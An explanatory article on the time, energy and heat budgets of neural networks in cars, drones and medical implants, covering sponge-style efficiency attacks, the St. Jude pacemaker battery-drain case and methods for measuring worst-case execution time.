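# Energy and time limits of neural networks on embedded devices: safety in vehicles, drones and medical devices

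## Neural networks on devices with limited power, heat and time

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights set during training and adds up the results. Many networks run on embedded devices, which are small computers built into larger machines to do one job. A car may use a network to find pedestrians in a camera image, a drone may use one to spot obstacles, and a wearable or implanted monitor may use one to classify a heart rhythm. One run of a trained network on one input is called an inference, and the time from input to output is its latency.

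An embedded device's battery holds a fixed amount of energy, its casing can shed a limited amount of heat, and results that arrive after a deadline are useless. A device that exceeds one of these limits can fail even if every answer it computes is correct. This can happen by accident, for example on a hot day or in a crowded street, or through a deliberate attack. Efficiency attacks, also called sponge, energy-latency, latency or slowdown attacks, increase the time, energy or memory a model uses.

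### Energy is power multiplied by time

For each camera frame, an embedded chip loads the image into memory and runs the network one layer at a time. For each layer, it fetches the weights, multiplies and adds, and stores the intermediate values (the activations). Ordinary software then usually processes the output of the last layer. According to *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the energy of one inference depends largely on the number of arithmetic operations and the number of memory accesses.

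Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy, so energy in joules is power in watts multiplied by time in seconds. For example, a chip that draws 5 watts while it works and needs 40 milliseconds per frame (the figures are invented) uses 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 joules per inference. At ten frames a second, it uses 2 joules every second if it draws nothing between frames. If each frame takes 80 milliseconds instead, each inference uses 0.4 joules and the network drains the battery twice as fast, although every result still arrives before the next frame. At 120 milliseconds per frame, the chip can no longer keep up with the camera, which delivers a new frame every 100 milliseconds.

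A chip's power consumption has two parts, static and dynamic. Static power leaks away whenever the chip is on and rises with temperature. Dynamic power depends on how much of the chip is active, the voltage and the clock speed. Shumailov and colleagues use this split to list what an attacker can influence: activity and running time directly, temperature and clock speed indirectly.

The split between static and dynamic power also explains why a slower clock may not save energy. Say 1 of the 5 watts is static and 4 are dynamic. Halving the clock halves the dynamic part to 2 watts but doubles the running time to 80 milliseconds, so one inference now uses 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 joules, a fifth more than before. Chips that lower the voltage along with the clock offset some of this increase, so total energy use can rise or fall, though Shumailov and colleagues write that it rises.

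### Correct answers and timely answers

Security engineers distinguish integrity from availability. For a neural network, integrity means that the system responds correctly, and availability means that it responds when somebody needs it. In *The Resurrecting Duckling*, a paper on small wireless devices, Stajano and Anderson (1999) argued that outside the military, availability is usually what matters most to users, since "all else counts little if the device cannot do what it should".

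Research on attacks against neural networks long concentrated on failures of integrity. The standard example is an altered road sign that makes a network read a 30 mph limit as 60. An efficiency attack can leave the network's answer unchanged. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that attackers often do this on purpose, so a monitor that checks only the quality of the answers may miss the attack. The monitor would also have to measure running time or power use, or check for other signs of unusual input.

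The other distinction is between average and worst-case use of energy and time. Chip designers and model designers mostly advertise the average, which is reasonable for estimating an electricity bill, but a safety engineer needs an upper bound. The upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware is called its worst-case execution time. The longest observed time does not establish this bound, because an untested input may be slower. Published attacks generally don't establish it either. Gu and colleagues reserve "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proven or exhaustively established, and they observe that most attack papers have only found inputs that take a lot of time or energy. An attack that doubles latency therefore shows that the true maximum is at least double, but not how much higher it is.

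### Four ways a device runs out

A result's deadline is the latest time at which it is still useful, and its slack is the time left before the deadline when it arrives. An inference that takes 40 milliseconds against a deadline of 100 has 60 milliseconds of slack, so it still meets the deadline if an attack doubles its latency but misses it if the attack triples it. The consequences of a miss depend on the rest of the machine. Gu and colleagues write that a car that detects a pedestrian one second late may as well not have detected the pedestrian, but they say this depends on how far ahead the car plans and on its fallback, which is what the device does when a result is late or missing or energy runs low.

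A neural network can drain a device's battery even if every result arrives on time. Engineers give each function an energy budget, which is the amount of energy the device may use for it over a mission or over the life of the battery. Excess energy use adds up gradually, without a visible fault at any one moment. Late frames stop once the load drops, but a flat battery disables a sensor until someone recharges or replaces it, which can require surgery if the device is an implant.

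Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat. When the cooling cannot keep up, the chip lowers its clock speed, which is called thermal throttling. Everything on the chip then runs slower, including inference on ordinary inputs. A hotter chip also leaks more static power, which heats it somewhat further. Shumailov and colleagues cite an estimate that a rise of 15°C doubles the failure rate of components. In their own tests, they several times drove graphics processors (GPUs) past the throttling point and sometimes crashed the driver software. This shows that the effect is physically possible, but a GPU is a poor stand-in for a low-power chip in a sealed case, which produces less heat but is also less able to shed it.

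Finally, a neural network can leave other software on the same chip without enough processor time or memory bandwidth. A drone's processor may run flight control and radio links alongside the network, so extra inference work leaves less of these resources for those tasks. The network could then meet its own deadline while the flight controller misses one, and a test that times only the network would not detect the failure.

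For all four, the effect on the system depends on more than how much the model's resource use increases. Researchers usually report an amplification factor, which is resource use under attack divided by resource use on comparable ordinary inputs. This factor means little unless one knows which resource was measured, and Gu and colleagues argue that even then it does not determine whether the system fails. Failure also depends on the system's slack, any limits already in place, how resources are shared and what the fallback is, so a factor of two can be harmless in one device and fatal in another.

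### Why a lower average makes cost less predictable

A plain image network does the same arithmetic for every image of a given size, so a blank wall takes as many multiplications as a busy junction. This is wasteful, and engineers have found several ways to do less work on easy inputs. With almost all of them, the amount of computation depends on what the input contains.

Early exit reduces a network's average computation by letting it stop at an intermediate layer once its confidence score is high enough. Suppose that 80% of images exit after 30% of the network's arithmetic and the rest go through to the end. The average is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 of the full arithmetic. The maximum rises slightly, because checking whether to exit takes some extra computation. If a designer sizes the battery for the average and an attacker makes every image go through the whole network, the network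 does about 2.3 times the planned arithmetic.

Some accelerators offer similar savings by skipping multiplications by zero, which add nothing to a sum, and the memory traffic that goes with them. Many networks produce such zeros by replacing every negative activation with zero. The share of activations that are zero is called the activation sparsity. On an accelerator that skips zeros, processing an image that produces fewer of them uses more energy. A chip that does not skip zeros has no such savings to lose, and Gu and colleagues note that ordinary GPU software generally does not skip them.

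*Energy-Latency Attacks*, an earlier survey (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche et al., 2025), describes the common effect of such attacks as forcing a system back into its default, unoptimised state. For early exit and zero-skipping, this means an attacker can undo roughly the optimisation's savings and not much more. Other stages have no such natural limit. The step that removes duplicate boxes after object detection takes longer the more candidate boxes it receives, and in common implementations the work grows roughly with the square of their number.

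These optimisations save energy over a day of normal use, but it would be a mistake to design the battery, cooling and schedule as though that saving were guaranteed. A network that performs the same number of operations for every input is easier to reason about, though its running time can still vary with cache and memory behaviour.

### Battery draining before neural networks

Attacking a device through its battery is an old idea. Stajano and Anderson considered a wireless thermometer that gives its reading to anyone nearby who asks and sleeps most of the time to save energy. A malicious user can keep waking it with requests that are each legitimate on their own, an attack they named the sleep deprivation torture. They thought it much more powerful than tying up a processor, because once the battery is flat the attacker "can stop and walk away". They were not convinced by blacklisting the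 attacker, because it takes storage and the attacker could come in by several routes. They preferred to reserve a guaranteed share of the energy for the device's main job, such as an hourly report to the weather office, and let all other requests compete for the rest.

Using a software-controlled radio, Halperin and colleagues (2008) found in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* that a commercial implantable defibrillator kept communicating with a device that had never proved its identity. This communication uses battery energy.

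In August 2016 an investment firm, Muddy Waters, made public claims about heart devices from St. Jude Medical, a company that Abbott then bought. Fortune (2017) reported that the warnings concerned two main attacks, one that paced the heart at dangerous rates and one that drained the battery. It also reported that Muddy Waters was betting on a fall in St. Jude's shares, which made independent confirmation important. On 9 January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, confirmed that an intruder could alter the transmitter in a patient's home and use it to reprogram the implant, which could rapidly drain the battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. Payne (2017), *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified in St. Jude Medical's Implantable Cardiac Devices*, reproduces the FDA notice in full. *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability* (2017), an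 advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes the underlying flaw, which was that the transmitter and the company's server communicated without any check of either one's identity.

The second notice, the FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (29 August 2017), covered the pacemakers themselves, 465,000 of them in the United States, but not defibrillators. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the battery flaw most clearly. The devices accepted any number of correctly formatted radio wake-up commands, so a nearby attacker could shorten the battery's life by sending them repeatedly. The advisory rated the severity of this flaw at 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for a flaw that let an attacker issue unauthorised commands.

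Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. In earlier updates, 0.003% of devices had lost all function. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would fail if every affected US patient had the update. According to both notices, the FDA knew of no patient harm from the flaws.

None of these cases involved a neural network. The thermometer and the implants lost energy, or could have, through radio traffic and altered settings. The cases show that battery draining is a recognised hazard in safety-critical devices, but not how easily someone could drain a battery through a neural network's input.

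### A new route to the same harm

In 2020 Shumailov and colleagues, including Ross Anderson, co-author of the 1999 paper, argued that neural networks open such a route. They noted that a network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size, because hardware and algorithms save work on typical inputs. An attacker who can choose the input can therefore search for one that takes unusually large amounts of time or energy. They called such inputs sponge examples, and believed this to be the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system.

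In the familiar kind of denial of service, an attacker floods a network connection with traffic to exhaust bandwidth or server connections, and limiting the rate or size of requests helps against it. Gu and colleagues stress that an efficiency attack needs no such volume, since one well-formed input of ordinary size can cause the extra work inside the model. The pacemaker flaw was closer to flooding, because each wake-up command used little energy and the harm came from repetition. A cap on commands deals with that flaw, but a similar cap would not protect a car whose camera delivers thirty frames a second whether or not someone has tampered with the scene.

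The 2020 argument applied less clearly to vehicles, drones and implants than its headline results might suggest. The large increases were in language models. Shumailov and colleagues called the effect "less pronounced" for vision, which most cars and drones depend on. They simulated their custom accelerator and left deliberate throttling for others to study. Their advice on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, needs no further experiment to support it. They wrote that engineers of real-time systems using machine learning will have to pay more attention to worst-case behaviour.

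An engineer or assessor who must show that a device stays within its limits can apply that advice in steps. They first set budgets for time, energy and heat, which define when a measurement is too high. They then measure the time and energy the network uses and the heat it produces on the real hardware, and find the stages where these amounts depend on the input. They can judge whether a published attack would disable this particular device only after these steps. The engineer can then limit the work each stage may do, plan the fallback for when a limit is reached, and submit the evidence to a regulator.

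## Setting the time, energy and heat budgets of a vehicle, a drone and an implant

The time, energy and heat budgets of a neural network depend on what the machine has to do. A car has to stop before it hits something, a drone has to do the same while staying in the air, and an implant has to run for years between surgeries. These tasks set the total budgets, and the network gets only what the sensors, motors, radio and other software leave. The calculations need little more than school physics, but their inputs are often uncertain.

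### How late a car can notice an obstacle

A car keeps moving at its full speed v until the brakes engage. If the delay between an obstacle coming into view and the start of braking is t, the car covers v × t in that time. It then covers another v²/(2a) while it brakes at a constant deceleration a, so:

stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking at 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, covers 900/14, or 64 metres, between the start of braking and the stop. A faster computer cannot shorten that distance, but every extra 100 milliseconds of delay before braking adds 3 metres to the total.

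To get a deadline, the engineer rearranges the formula. If the sensors recognise an obstacle at distance d, the longest delay that still lets the car stop in time is:

t = (d − v²/(2a)) / v

A car that recognises a stationary vehicle at 100 metres has a time allowance of about 1.2 seconds. At 80 metres it has 0.52 seconds, and at 60 metres it has none, because it is driving too fast for its sensors. Rain that halves the grip can use up the whole allowance, because the braking distance at 4 m/s² is 112 metres. In town, at 14 m/s (50 km/h) on a dry road, the car has 0.43 seconds if a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead.

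The network can use only part of this time. An obstacle may appear just after the camera has taken a frame, so the car cannot react until the next frame. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Boroujerdian, Genc and colleagues, 2019), a study of drones, therefore defines response time as the latency from sensing to action plus one interval between frames. At thirty frames a second, that interval is 33 milliseconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels one metre. Suppose the car from the 80-metre example has a tracker that waits for two more frames (67 milliseconds) before accepting a detection, and that planning and brake pressure take 200 milliseconds. Subtracting these delays and the frame interval from the original 520 milliseconds leaves about 220 milliseconds for the network and its post-processing.

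Some papers instead give a single deadline. *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi) states, citing earlier work, that Level 4 and Level 5 driving systems must produce perception output in under 30 milliseconds. The levels, defined by the engineering society SAE International, grade how much of the driving the system does. A Level 4 system drives without human backup under set conditions, and a Level 5 system does so everywhere. The deadline depends on the vehicle's speed, sensor range and brakes, which the levels do not specify. A campus shuttle at 5 m/s and a motorway lorry can both be Level 4, but the shuttle travels only half a metre in 100 milliseconds.

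The 30-millisecond figure makes more sense as a frame interval. A system that receives 33 frames a second and handles them one at a time must finish each in about 30 milliseconds to keep up, which is a requirement on throughput. At 30 m/s, a car travels 0.9 metres while waiting for one result that is 30 milliseconds late, which may or may not matter, but a backlog that grows with every frame eventually exceeds any allowance for delay. A useful requirement for a particular car includes the speed, detection distance, road surface and number of milliseconds, and specifies whether the time is measured from the camera or from the network's input.

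### What the computer costs a car in range

The energy budget of an electric car is much looser. In *From Smarter to Hungrier*, Peltonen (2026) measured the power draw of a driver-assistance setup in a laboratory. The setup had an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin computer, a laser scanner (lidar), a stereo camera and two thermal cameras. It drew 85 watts idle and 108 watts with the computer's processor at 40% load. The computer accounted for only 35 of those 108 watts, less than the lidar. Running a neural network would draw more power, since the computer was only reading sensor data and saving it to disk. The measurements are also coarse, as every value is a multiple of 2.35 watts, which matches a current reading in steps of 0.01 amperes at the laboratory's supply voltage of 235 volts.

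For complete driving systems, Peltonen had to rely on estimates from companies and industry observers, which were 70–150 watts for Tesla's driving computers in normal use and 800–1,000 watts for the computing in a "robotaxi". *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving*, a 2020 survey, already gave similarly high figures: 500 watts for the Nvidia Drive PX Pegasus computer, over 1,000 with sensors and other equipment, and almost 2,000 if the manufacturer duplicates the system for reliability. Total power use has not fallen as chips have become more efficient, because designers use part of the gain for more computation. Nvidia's newer Thor T5000 module for robots draws 40–130 watts, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*, while the Orin module that Peltonen used is configurable from 15 to 75 watts.

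The effect on range grows with the time the car takes to cover the distance. A 1,000-watt system uses 1 kilowatt-hour on a 100-kilometre trip at 100 km/h. An electric car needs roughly 15–20 kilowatt-hours for the same trip, so the system adds 5–7%, in line with Peltonen's estimate of about 5%. In traffic at 25 km/h, the trip takes four hours and the system uses 4 kilowatt-hours, a fifth or more of the driving energy.

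Mohan, Sripad and colleagues (2019), in *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification*, modelled second by second how automation affects the range of a Tesla Model 3 with an 80 kWh battery. Their model predicted a range of 309 miles for the ordinary car, against an official 310, which gives some confidence in its other results. Each extra 100 watts of computing reduced range by about 1%. In one comparison without lidar, raising the computing load from 150 to 500 watts reduced range by 6 percentage points in mixed driving and 9 in the city. Over all their simulations, automation with lidar cut range by a median of 9% in mixed driving and 14% in the city, but part of that loss came from the sensors and the air resistance of a roof-mounted lidar.

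Saving perception energy has a correspondingly modest effect on range. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025) reports cutting perception energy by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5, which increased driving range by 3.9–8.5%. Car makers will want that extra range, but safe arrival does not depend on it. By Mohan and colleagues' rule, doubling even a 500-watt load reduces range by about 5%, so a car whose network suddenly used twice its planned power would still get home.

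Emissions can be a reason to limit the power of a car's computer. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2023) calculated in *Data Centers on Wheels* that if about 95% of vehicles drove themselves, each computer would have to stay below 1.2 kilowatts to keep the fleet's computing emissions below those of data centres. This climate target is unrelated to whether an individual car can finish its trip.

Heat is a more serious constraint. The computer sits in a small space, the car may have been standing in the sun, and the 2020 survey lists heat removal as a separate problem. A car has room for fans or liquid cooling, so the designer can usually increase the heat budget. If the cooling is inadequate, thermal throttling slows the computer, so its computations take up more of the time budget.

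### How fast a drone may fly

A drone's stopping distance follows the same formula, but the engineer usually solves it for speed, because a drone that computes slowly can fly slowly. To stop before an obstacle that it first senses at distance d, it must satisfy

v × t + v²/(2a) = d

Multiplying by 2a gives the quadratic v² + 2atv − 2ad = 0, whose positive solution is the highest safe speed:

v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

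With braking of 5 m/s² and a sensing distance of 10 metres, 2d/a is 4. A drone that reacts in 0.1 seconds can fly at 5 × (√4.01 − 0.1), or 9.5 m/s, and one that reacts in 1 second can fly at 6.2 m/s. The loss is proportionally larger when the drone cannot see as far:

| Reaction time | Safe speed, sensing 10 m ahead | Safe speed, sensing 2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 9.5 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 9.0 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
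| 0.5 s | 7.8 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| 1 s | 6.2 m/s | 1.7 m/s |

*MAVBench* (Boroujerdian, Genc and colleagues, 2019), a simulator and set of test programs for drones, applies this formula to a simulated DJI Matrice 100. The drone's speed limit falls from 8.83 m/s with an instant response to 1.57 m/s with a response time of 4 seconds. Both speeds are consistent with braking at 6 m/s² and a sensing distance of 6.5 metres.

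The reaction time t again includes the frame interval. If the drone finishes processing one frame before it takes the next, the interval equals the latency, so t is twice the latency. A drone that needs 100 milliseconds per frame belongs in the second row of the table. Overlapping the stages shortens the interval, because the drone can take a new frame as soon as its slowest stage is free. With stages of 60, 30 and 10 milliseconds, t falls from 200 to 160 milliseconds. Boroujerdian and colleagues warn that passing data between parallel processes can lengthen the latency and cancel the gain.

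The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the obstacle stands still. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, a 2026 paper, extends an earlier analysis of this kind to moving obstacles and adds the time the tracker needs to confirm that an obstacle is real. If an object approaches at 3 m/s, it covers 3 × (t + v/a) metres while the drone reacts and brakes, which reduces the 10 metres the drone has to stop in. The safe speed drops from 9.5 to 7.0 m/s at a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and from 6.2 to 3.6 m/s at 1 second. At these lower speeds, the drone stops just as the object reaches it.

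Swerving is often better than stopping, but it also takes time. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can push itself sideways, and *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds the time for this rotation to the delay when it calculates the top speed for dodging a pole. Larger drones that look much further ahead have more time. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) calculates that its camera system for keeping drones clear of other aircraft could reliably detect one type of drone at 287 metres and another at 525. If the aircraft approach head-on, that leaves 14 and 13 seconds respectively. A 200-millisecond overrun is negligible at those distances, but it would cut the safe speed of the drone with 2-metre sensing by about a fifth.

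### Rotors, computers and heat sinks

Computing takes a small share of a drone's power because staying in the air takes so much. For MAVBench, Boroujerdian and colleagues metered the battery of a 3DR Solo, an off-the-shelf quadrotor, during a 50-second flight. They report that the rotors of such drones draw 300 to 400 watts and the computer uses less than 5% of the total. In the follow-up, they compared four computers, from an Nvidia Jetson TX2 embedded module to an Intel i9 desktop processor, and computing's share ranged from 3% to 24%.

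A slow computer nevertheless wastes a lot of energy, because it keeps the rotors running for longer. *AutoPilot* (2021), on designing chips for drones, expresses this as an equation:

mission energy = (rotor power + computing power + other power) × distance / safe speed

Ignoring its other electronics, a drone with 350 watts of rotor power and a 10-watt computer needs 105 seconds and 38 kilojoules to fly one kilometre at the safe speed above for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. With a reaction time of 1 second, it needs 162 seconds and 58 kilojoules, 54% more. Doubling the computer's power without changing the flight time would add less than 3% to the energy used. Faster processing also saved energy in a simulation by Boroujerdian and colleagues. When they raised the speed of a drone's position-tracking software from 1 to 8 frames a second on a circular course, its top speed rose from 1 to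 5 m/s, with the failure rate held to 20%, and the energy for the course fell from 76.9 to 21.1 kilojoules.

More computing power does not always raise a drone's safe speed, because the drone has to carry the computer's cooling. The TX2 weighs 144 grams, including a 59-gram heat sink, and the i9 weighs 1,109 grams, including a 603-gram heat sink. Thrust that holds up the extra weight is not available for braking. In the researchers' model, switching from the TX2 to the i9 improved t in the safe-speed formula but reduced the drone's maximum acceleration, which is also in the formula, from 9.8 m/s² to 2.3 m/s².

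With both effects included, the i7, a mid-range desktop processor, gave the highest top speed at 5.8 m/s, and the i9 gave the lowest at 4.9 m/s. The Jetson Xavier, a lighter embedded computer, used the least energy for a one-kilometre delivery, at 407 kilojoules compared with 623 for the i9. These results come from a model of one drone with chips that are now old, so they are a poor guide to which chip to buy, but the need to remove heat will still add weight to any drone that requires a heat sink.

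### Drones that weigh 27 grams

The smallest research drones face much the same problem with far less power. The Crazyflie, a quadrotor used in many studies, weighs 27 grams and measures 10 centimetres across. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues, 2026) reports that drones of this class use about 5 watts in total, of which 5–15% is available for electronics. That is too little for the embedded graphics processors used on larger drones, so a network has to run on a chip that draws milliwatts and has a few megabytes of memory.

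Drones have carried chips of this kind for years. *A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones* (2018) describes a navigation network that processed 18 frames a second using 3.5% of the drone's power. Niculescu and colleagues improved on that network. Theirs uses 3–4 millijoules per frame and reaches 19 frames a second, which works out to 57–76 milliwatts and is consistent with their figure of less than 1.6% of the drone's power. In *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026), the successor chip, GAP9, averages 60 milliwatts at its fastest setting on a Crazyflie with a 350 mAh battery. At a typical 3.7 volts, that battery holds 4.7 kilojoules, enough for about 15 minutes at 5 watts. Doubling the chip's consumption would shorten the flight by about 11 seconds.

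Time is scarcer. In flight tests, Niculescu and colleagues' drone was moving at 1.41 m/s when an obstacle appeared 1.5 metres ahead. It stopped 0.42 metres short, so it had some slack. Two frame intervals at 19 frames a second last 105 milliseconds, during which the drone would cover 0.15 metres. Most of the 1.08 metres it travelled before stopping must therefore have been braking distance.

An object detector on the same type of drone would have been too slow to avoid the obstacle. In *BlankSkip*, Marra, Motetti and colleagues (2026) ran a conventional detector on a Crazyflie at 1.5 frames a second and raised the average to 1.86 by stopping early on frames with nothing in them. At 1.5 frames a second and 1.41 m/s, the drone covers 0.94 metres per frame, so in the worst case it would travel 1.9 metres before it had a result, and hit the obstacle. In these tests the detector was used to find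 bottles and tin cans, not to avoid collisions. An engineer who wanted to use it for that would have to slow the drone down. The newer chip would help somewhat, as *GAP9Shield* (2024) reports latencies of 18–250 milliseconds for object detection, positioning and mapping, at under 100 milliwatts.

Below this size, power becomes the tighter limit. Niculescu and colleagues list a class of drones about 2 centimetres across that use around 0.1 watts in total. Five to fifteen per cent of that is 5–15 milliwatts, so a 60-milliwatt processor would use too much power, however fast it runs.

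### An implant's battery

A drone's rotors use so much power that a change in the network's consumption barely affects the total. An implant has no motor, and its other functions use so little power that a network can easily become the largest consumer.

Suppose an implant's battery holds 10 kilojoules of usable energy and has to last 10 years, or about 316 million seconds. Dividing one by the other gives an average of 32 microwatts for everything the device does, including sensing, stimulation, radio and leakage. If the existing functions already use all of it and the designer adds a network that averages 10 microwatts, the battery lasts

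10,000 J / (31.7 µW + 10 µW) = 240 million seconds

or about 7.6 years. The patient needs replacement surgery two years and five months early because of a load that would be invisible in the consumption of any drone. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular product.

They are close to those of a conventional pacemaker, though. Its lithium-iodine battery typically holds around 1 ampere-hour at 2.8 volts, or 10 kilojoules. Some of that is unavailable because the battery slowly discharges itself and the device must keep a reserve to give warning and keep working until surgery. Smaller implants have much less. Medtronic's Micra, a capsule that sits inside the heart, has a battery of roughly 120 milliampere-hours at about 3 volts, or 1.3 kilojoules. Over its expected life of around 12 years, that allows an average of 3.4 microwatts. Adding the same 10-microwatt network would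 cut its life to about 3 years.

Designers do better to start from an acceptable loss of battery life and calculate how much energy the network may use. If the 10-year device may lose at most 5% of its life, or six months, the network may average 1.7 microwatts, which is 0.14 joules a day. At the 3–4 millijoules per frame that Niculescu and colleagues measured on their drone, that allows 36 to 48 inferences a day. A heart-rhythm network works on a short one-dimensional signal and should need far less energy than an image network, but the designer still must multiply the energy per inference by the number of inferences and add the energy the chip leaks between them. GAP9 running continuously at 60 milliwatts would empty the 10-kilojoule battery in 46 hours.

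How often the network runs may depend on the patient. If a simple detector wakes the network only for suspicious heartbeats, it uses more energy in patients who have abnormal heartbeats more often. An energy budget based on the average patient would be too small for them.

This arithmetic helps explain where medical networks run today. Medtronic's LINQ II, a heart monitor that sits under the skin, records and transmits suspicious episodes, and the company's AccuRhythm AI network filters out false alarms on a server. In 2018, researchers at IBM and their colleagues demonstrated a network that predicts epileptic seizures from electrodes inside the skull, and ran it on a low-power chip intended for a wearable unit outside the body. Hearing aids such as Oticon's More and Phonak's Audéo Sphere run networks on the device itself, but their owners can recharge them or change the battery without surgery.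 A wearable that stores 1 kilojoule (an invented figure) and charges every night can use an average of 12 milliwatts, which is over 300 times the implant's average power budget, even though the wearable stores only a tenth as much energy.

Time is seldom the main difficulty in implants. At a heart rate of 60 beats a minute, a rhythm classifier has one second between beats. Pacing has to respond much faster, however, and should not have to wait for a neural network.

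### How warm an implant may get

ISO 14708-1, the general standard for active implants, limits the outer surfaces of an implant that is not meant to supply heat to 2°C above the normal body temperature of 37°C, both in normal operation and with any single fault. Standards for particular kinds of implant can modify this limit, so an assessor needs the current text for the device in question. For wearables, IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, limits parts that touch the patient for ten minutes or longer to 43°C, and the manufacturer must disclose any temperature above 41°C.

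A rough calculation turns 2°C into watts. Treat the implant as a sphere of radius r that gives off power P evenly into tissue with thermal conductivity k. Its surface then warms by

temperature rise = P / (4πkr)

Tissue conducts about 0.5 watts per metre per degree. At that conductivity, a sphere with a radius of 2 centimetres reaches the temperature limit at about 250 milliwatts, and one with a radius of 5 millimetres reaches it at about 63 milliwatts. This estimate cannot replace a measurement because it ignores blood flow, which carries heat away, and hot spots directly over a chip, which would lower the permitted power.

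It is good enough to rank the budgets. A pacemaker-sized device that averages 32 microwatts is nearly 8,000 times below its heat limit, and a more demanding network would drain its battery long before it noticeably warmed the tissue. Heat can become the tighter limit when an implant recharges or draws its power through the skin, because the implant can then sustain milliwatts and the charging itself also produces heat. A 60-milliwatt chip in the smaller sphere would already be at the heat limit.

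### Which budget binds first

The table lists the budget that a network would exhaust first if its consumption kept growing.

| Device | Binds first | Reason | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at motorway speed | Time | 100 ms costs 3 m; 100 W costs about 1% of range | A powerful computer with too little cooling |
| Drone of 2–3 kg | Time | A slow response lowers the safe speed, and the rotors run for longer | A computer whose heat sink weakens braking |
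| 27-gram drone | Time | The network uses 1–4% of the power, but a detector may manage only 1.5 frames a second | A still smaller drone, where power binds |
| Implant with a battery that cannot be recharged | Energy | About 32 µW on average for everything, often less | A large battery or a short planned life |
| Implant powered or recharged through the skin | Often heat | No surface more than 2°C above 37°C | A small battery with long gaps between charges |
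| Wearable charged every night | Energy for one day | Milliwatts on average | A tight case against the skin, where heat binds |

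## Measuring what the network costs on the real device

Before considering an attacker, an engineer needs to know the ordinary worst case, which is the most time and energy the network uses and the most heat it produces in normal use, such as on a hot day, in a crowded street or when the processor is busy with other work. A device that misses its deadlines under those conditions needs a faster chip or a smaller network, whether or not anyone attacks it.

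The engineer has to time the network on the device itself or calculate the time from a detailed model of the chip. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, timed ten image classifiers on an embedded device and found that the number of multiplications and additions is a limited guide to running time. That count leaves out other work on the data that passes between layers.

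### Calculating a bound and measuring one

Static analysis calculates a program's worst-case execution time without running it. A tool takes the compiled program, follows every path through it, and adds up the longest time each instruction could take on a model of the processor. The engineer has to supply a limit for every loop. If the model of the processor is correct, no input can take longer than the result. Measurement means running the program many times and keeping the longest time. The true worst case lies between the two:

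longest observed time ≤ worst-case execution time ≤ bound from static analysis

On a simple processor that runs one program, the gap can be small. Graphics processors make static analysis difficult, even for a plain image network, which seems well suited to it because its loops have the same length for every image. They run thousands of threads at once, and manufacturers publish little about the order in which the threads run. On most embedded boards, the graphics processor also shares memory with the central processor (CPU), so the time for one memory access depends on what every other program is doing.

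*Ripple* (2026) reports this effect on Nvidia's GB10, a chip whose CPU and GPU share one memory. The average time for a CPU memory access rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds when the GPU was streaming data. A program that makes 100,000 accesses, each of which has to wait for the one before, would therefore spend 12.6 milliseconds on them when running alone and 28.4 milliseconds while the GPU streams data, even with the same input.

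A static analysis meant to hold in all circumstances has to assume the slow case for every access, and 284 nanoseconds is only an average. The resulting bound is safe but may be so long that no affordable chip could meet it. *DARIS* (2025), a scheduler for running several networks on one GPU, calls such estimates overly conservative. Running one network at a time makes the timing predictable, but the GPU then processes fewer frames. *DARIS* instead predicts each network's time from its longest recent runs. This gives tighter estimates, but *DARIS* is meant for soft real-time systems, where an occasional late result is acceptable, unlike in emergency braking.

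Measurement can miss rare delays. In the usual arrangement, the CPU detects a new frame, submits the work to the GPU, waits for it to finish and passes on the result, so a delay in the operating system or the driver delays the frame. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, timed 50,000 runs of each of five image classifiers in this arrangement while other programs used the disk and memory. One small classifier, EfficientNet-B0, had a median time of 0.83 milliseconds and a maximum of 98 milliseconds, even though the program that launched it had a CPU core to itself.

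If a delay like that happens once in 50,000 frames, a five-minute test at thirty frames a second has about a 16% chance of including one. If a test of n frames contains no late frames, and late frames occur independently, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After a test of 50,000 frames with none late, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about six late frames an hour.

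Sinha and colleagues removed most of this variation by keeping the whole loop on the GPU. The gap between the fastest and slowest run fell to between 9 and 86 microseconds. They work for Nvidia and were testing their own software, mostly on a workstation card. However, they also found long delays in the CPU-driven version on an embedded board. Their change does not remove competition for the GPU's caches and memory, so it does not give a proven bound either.

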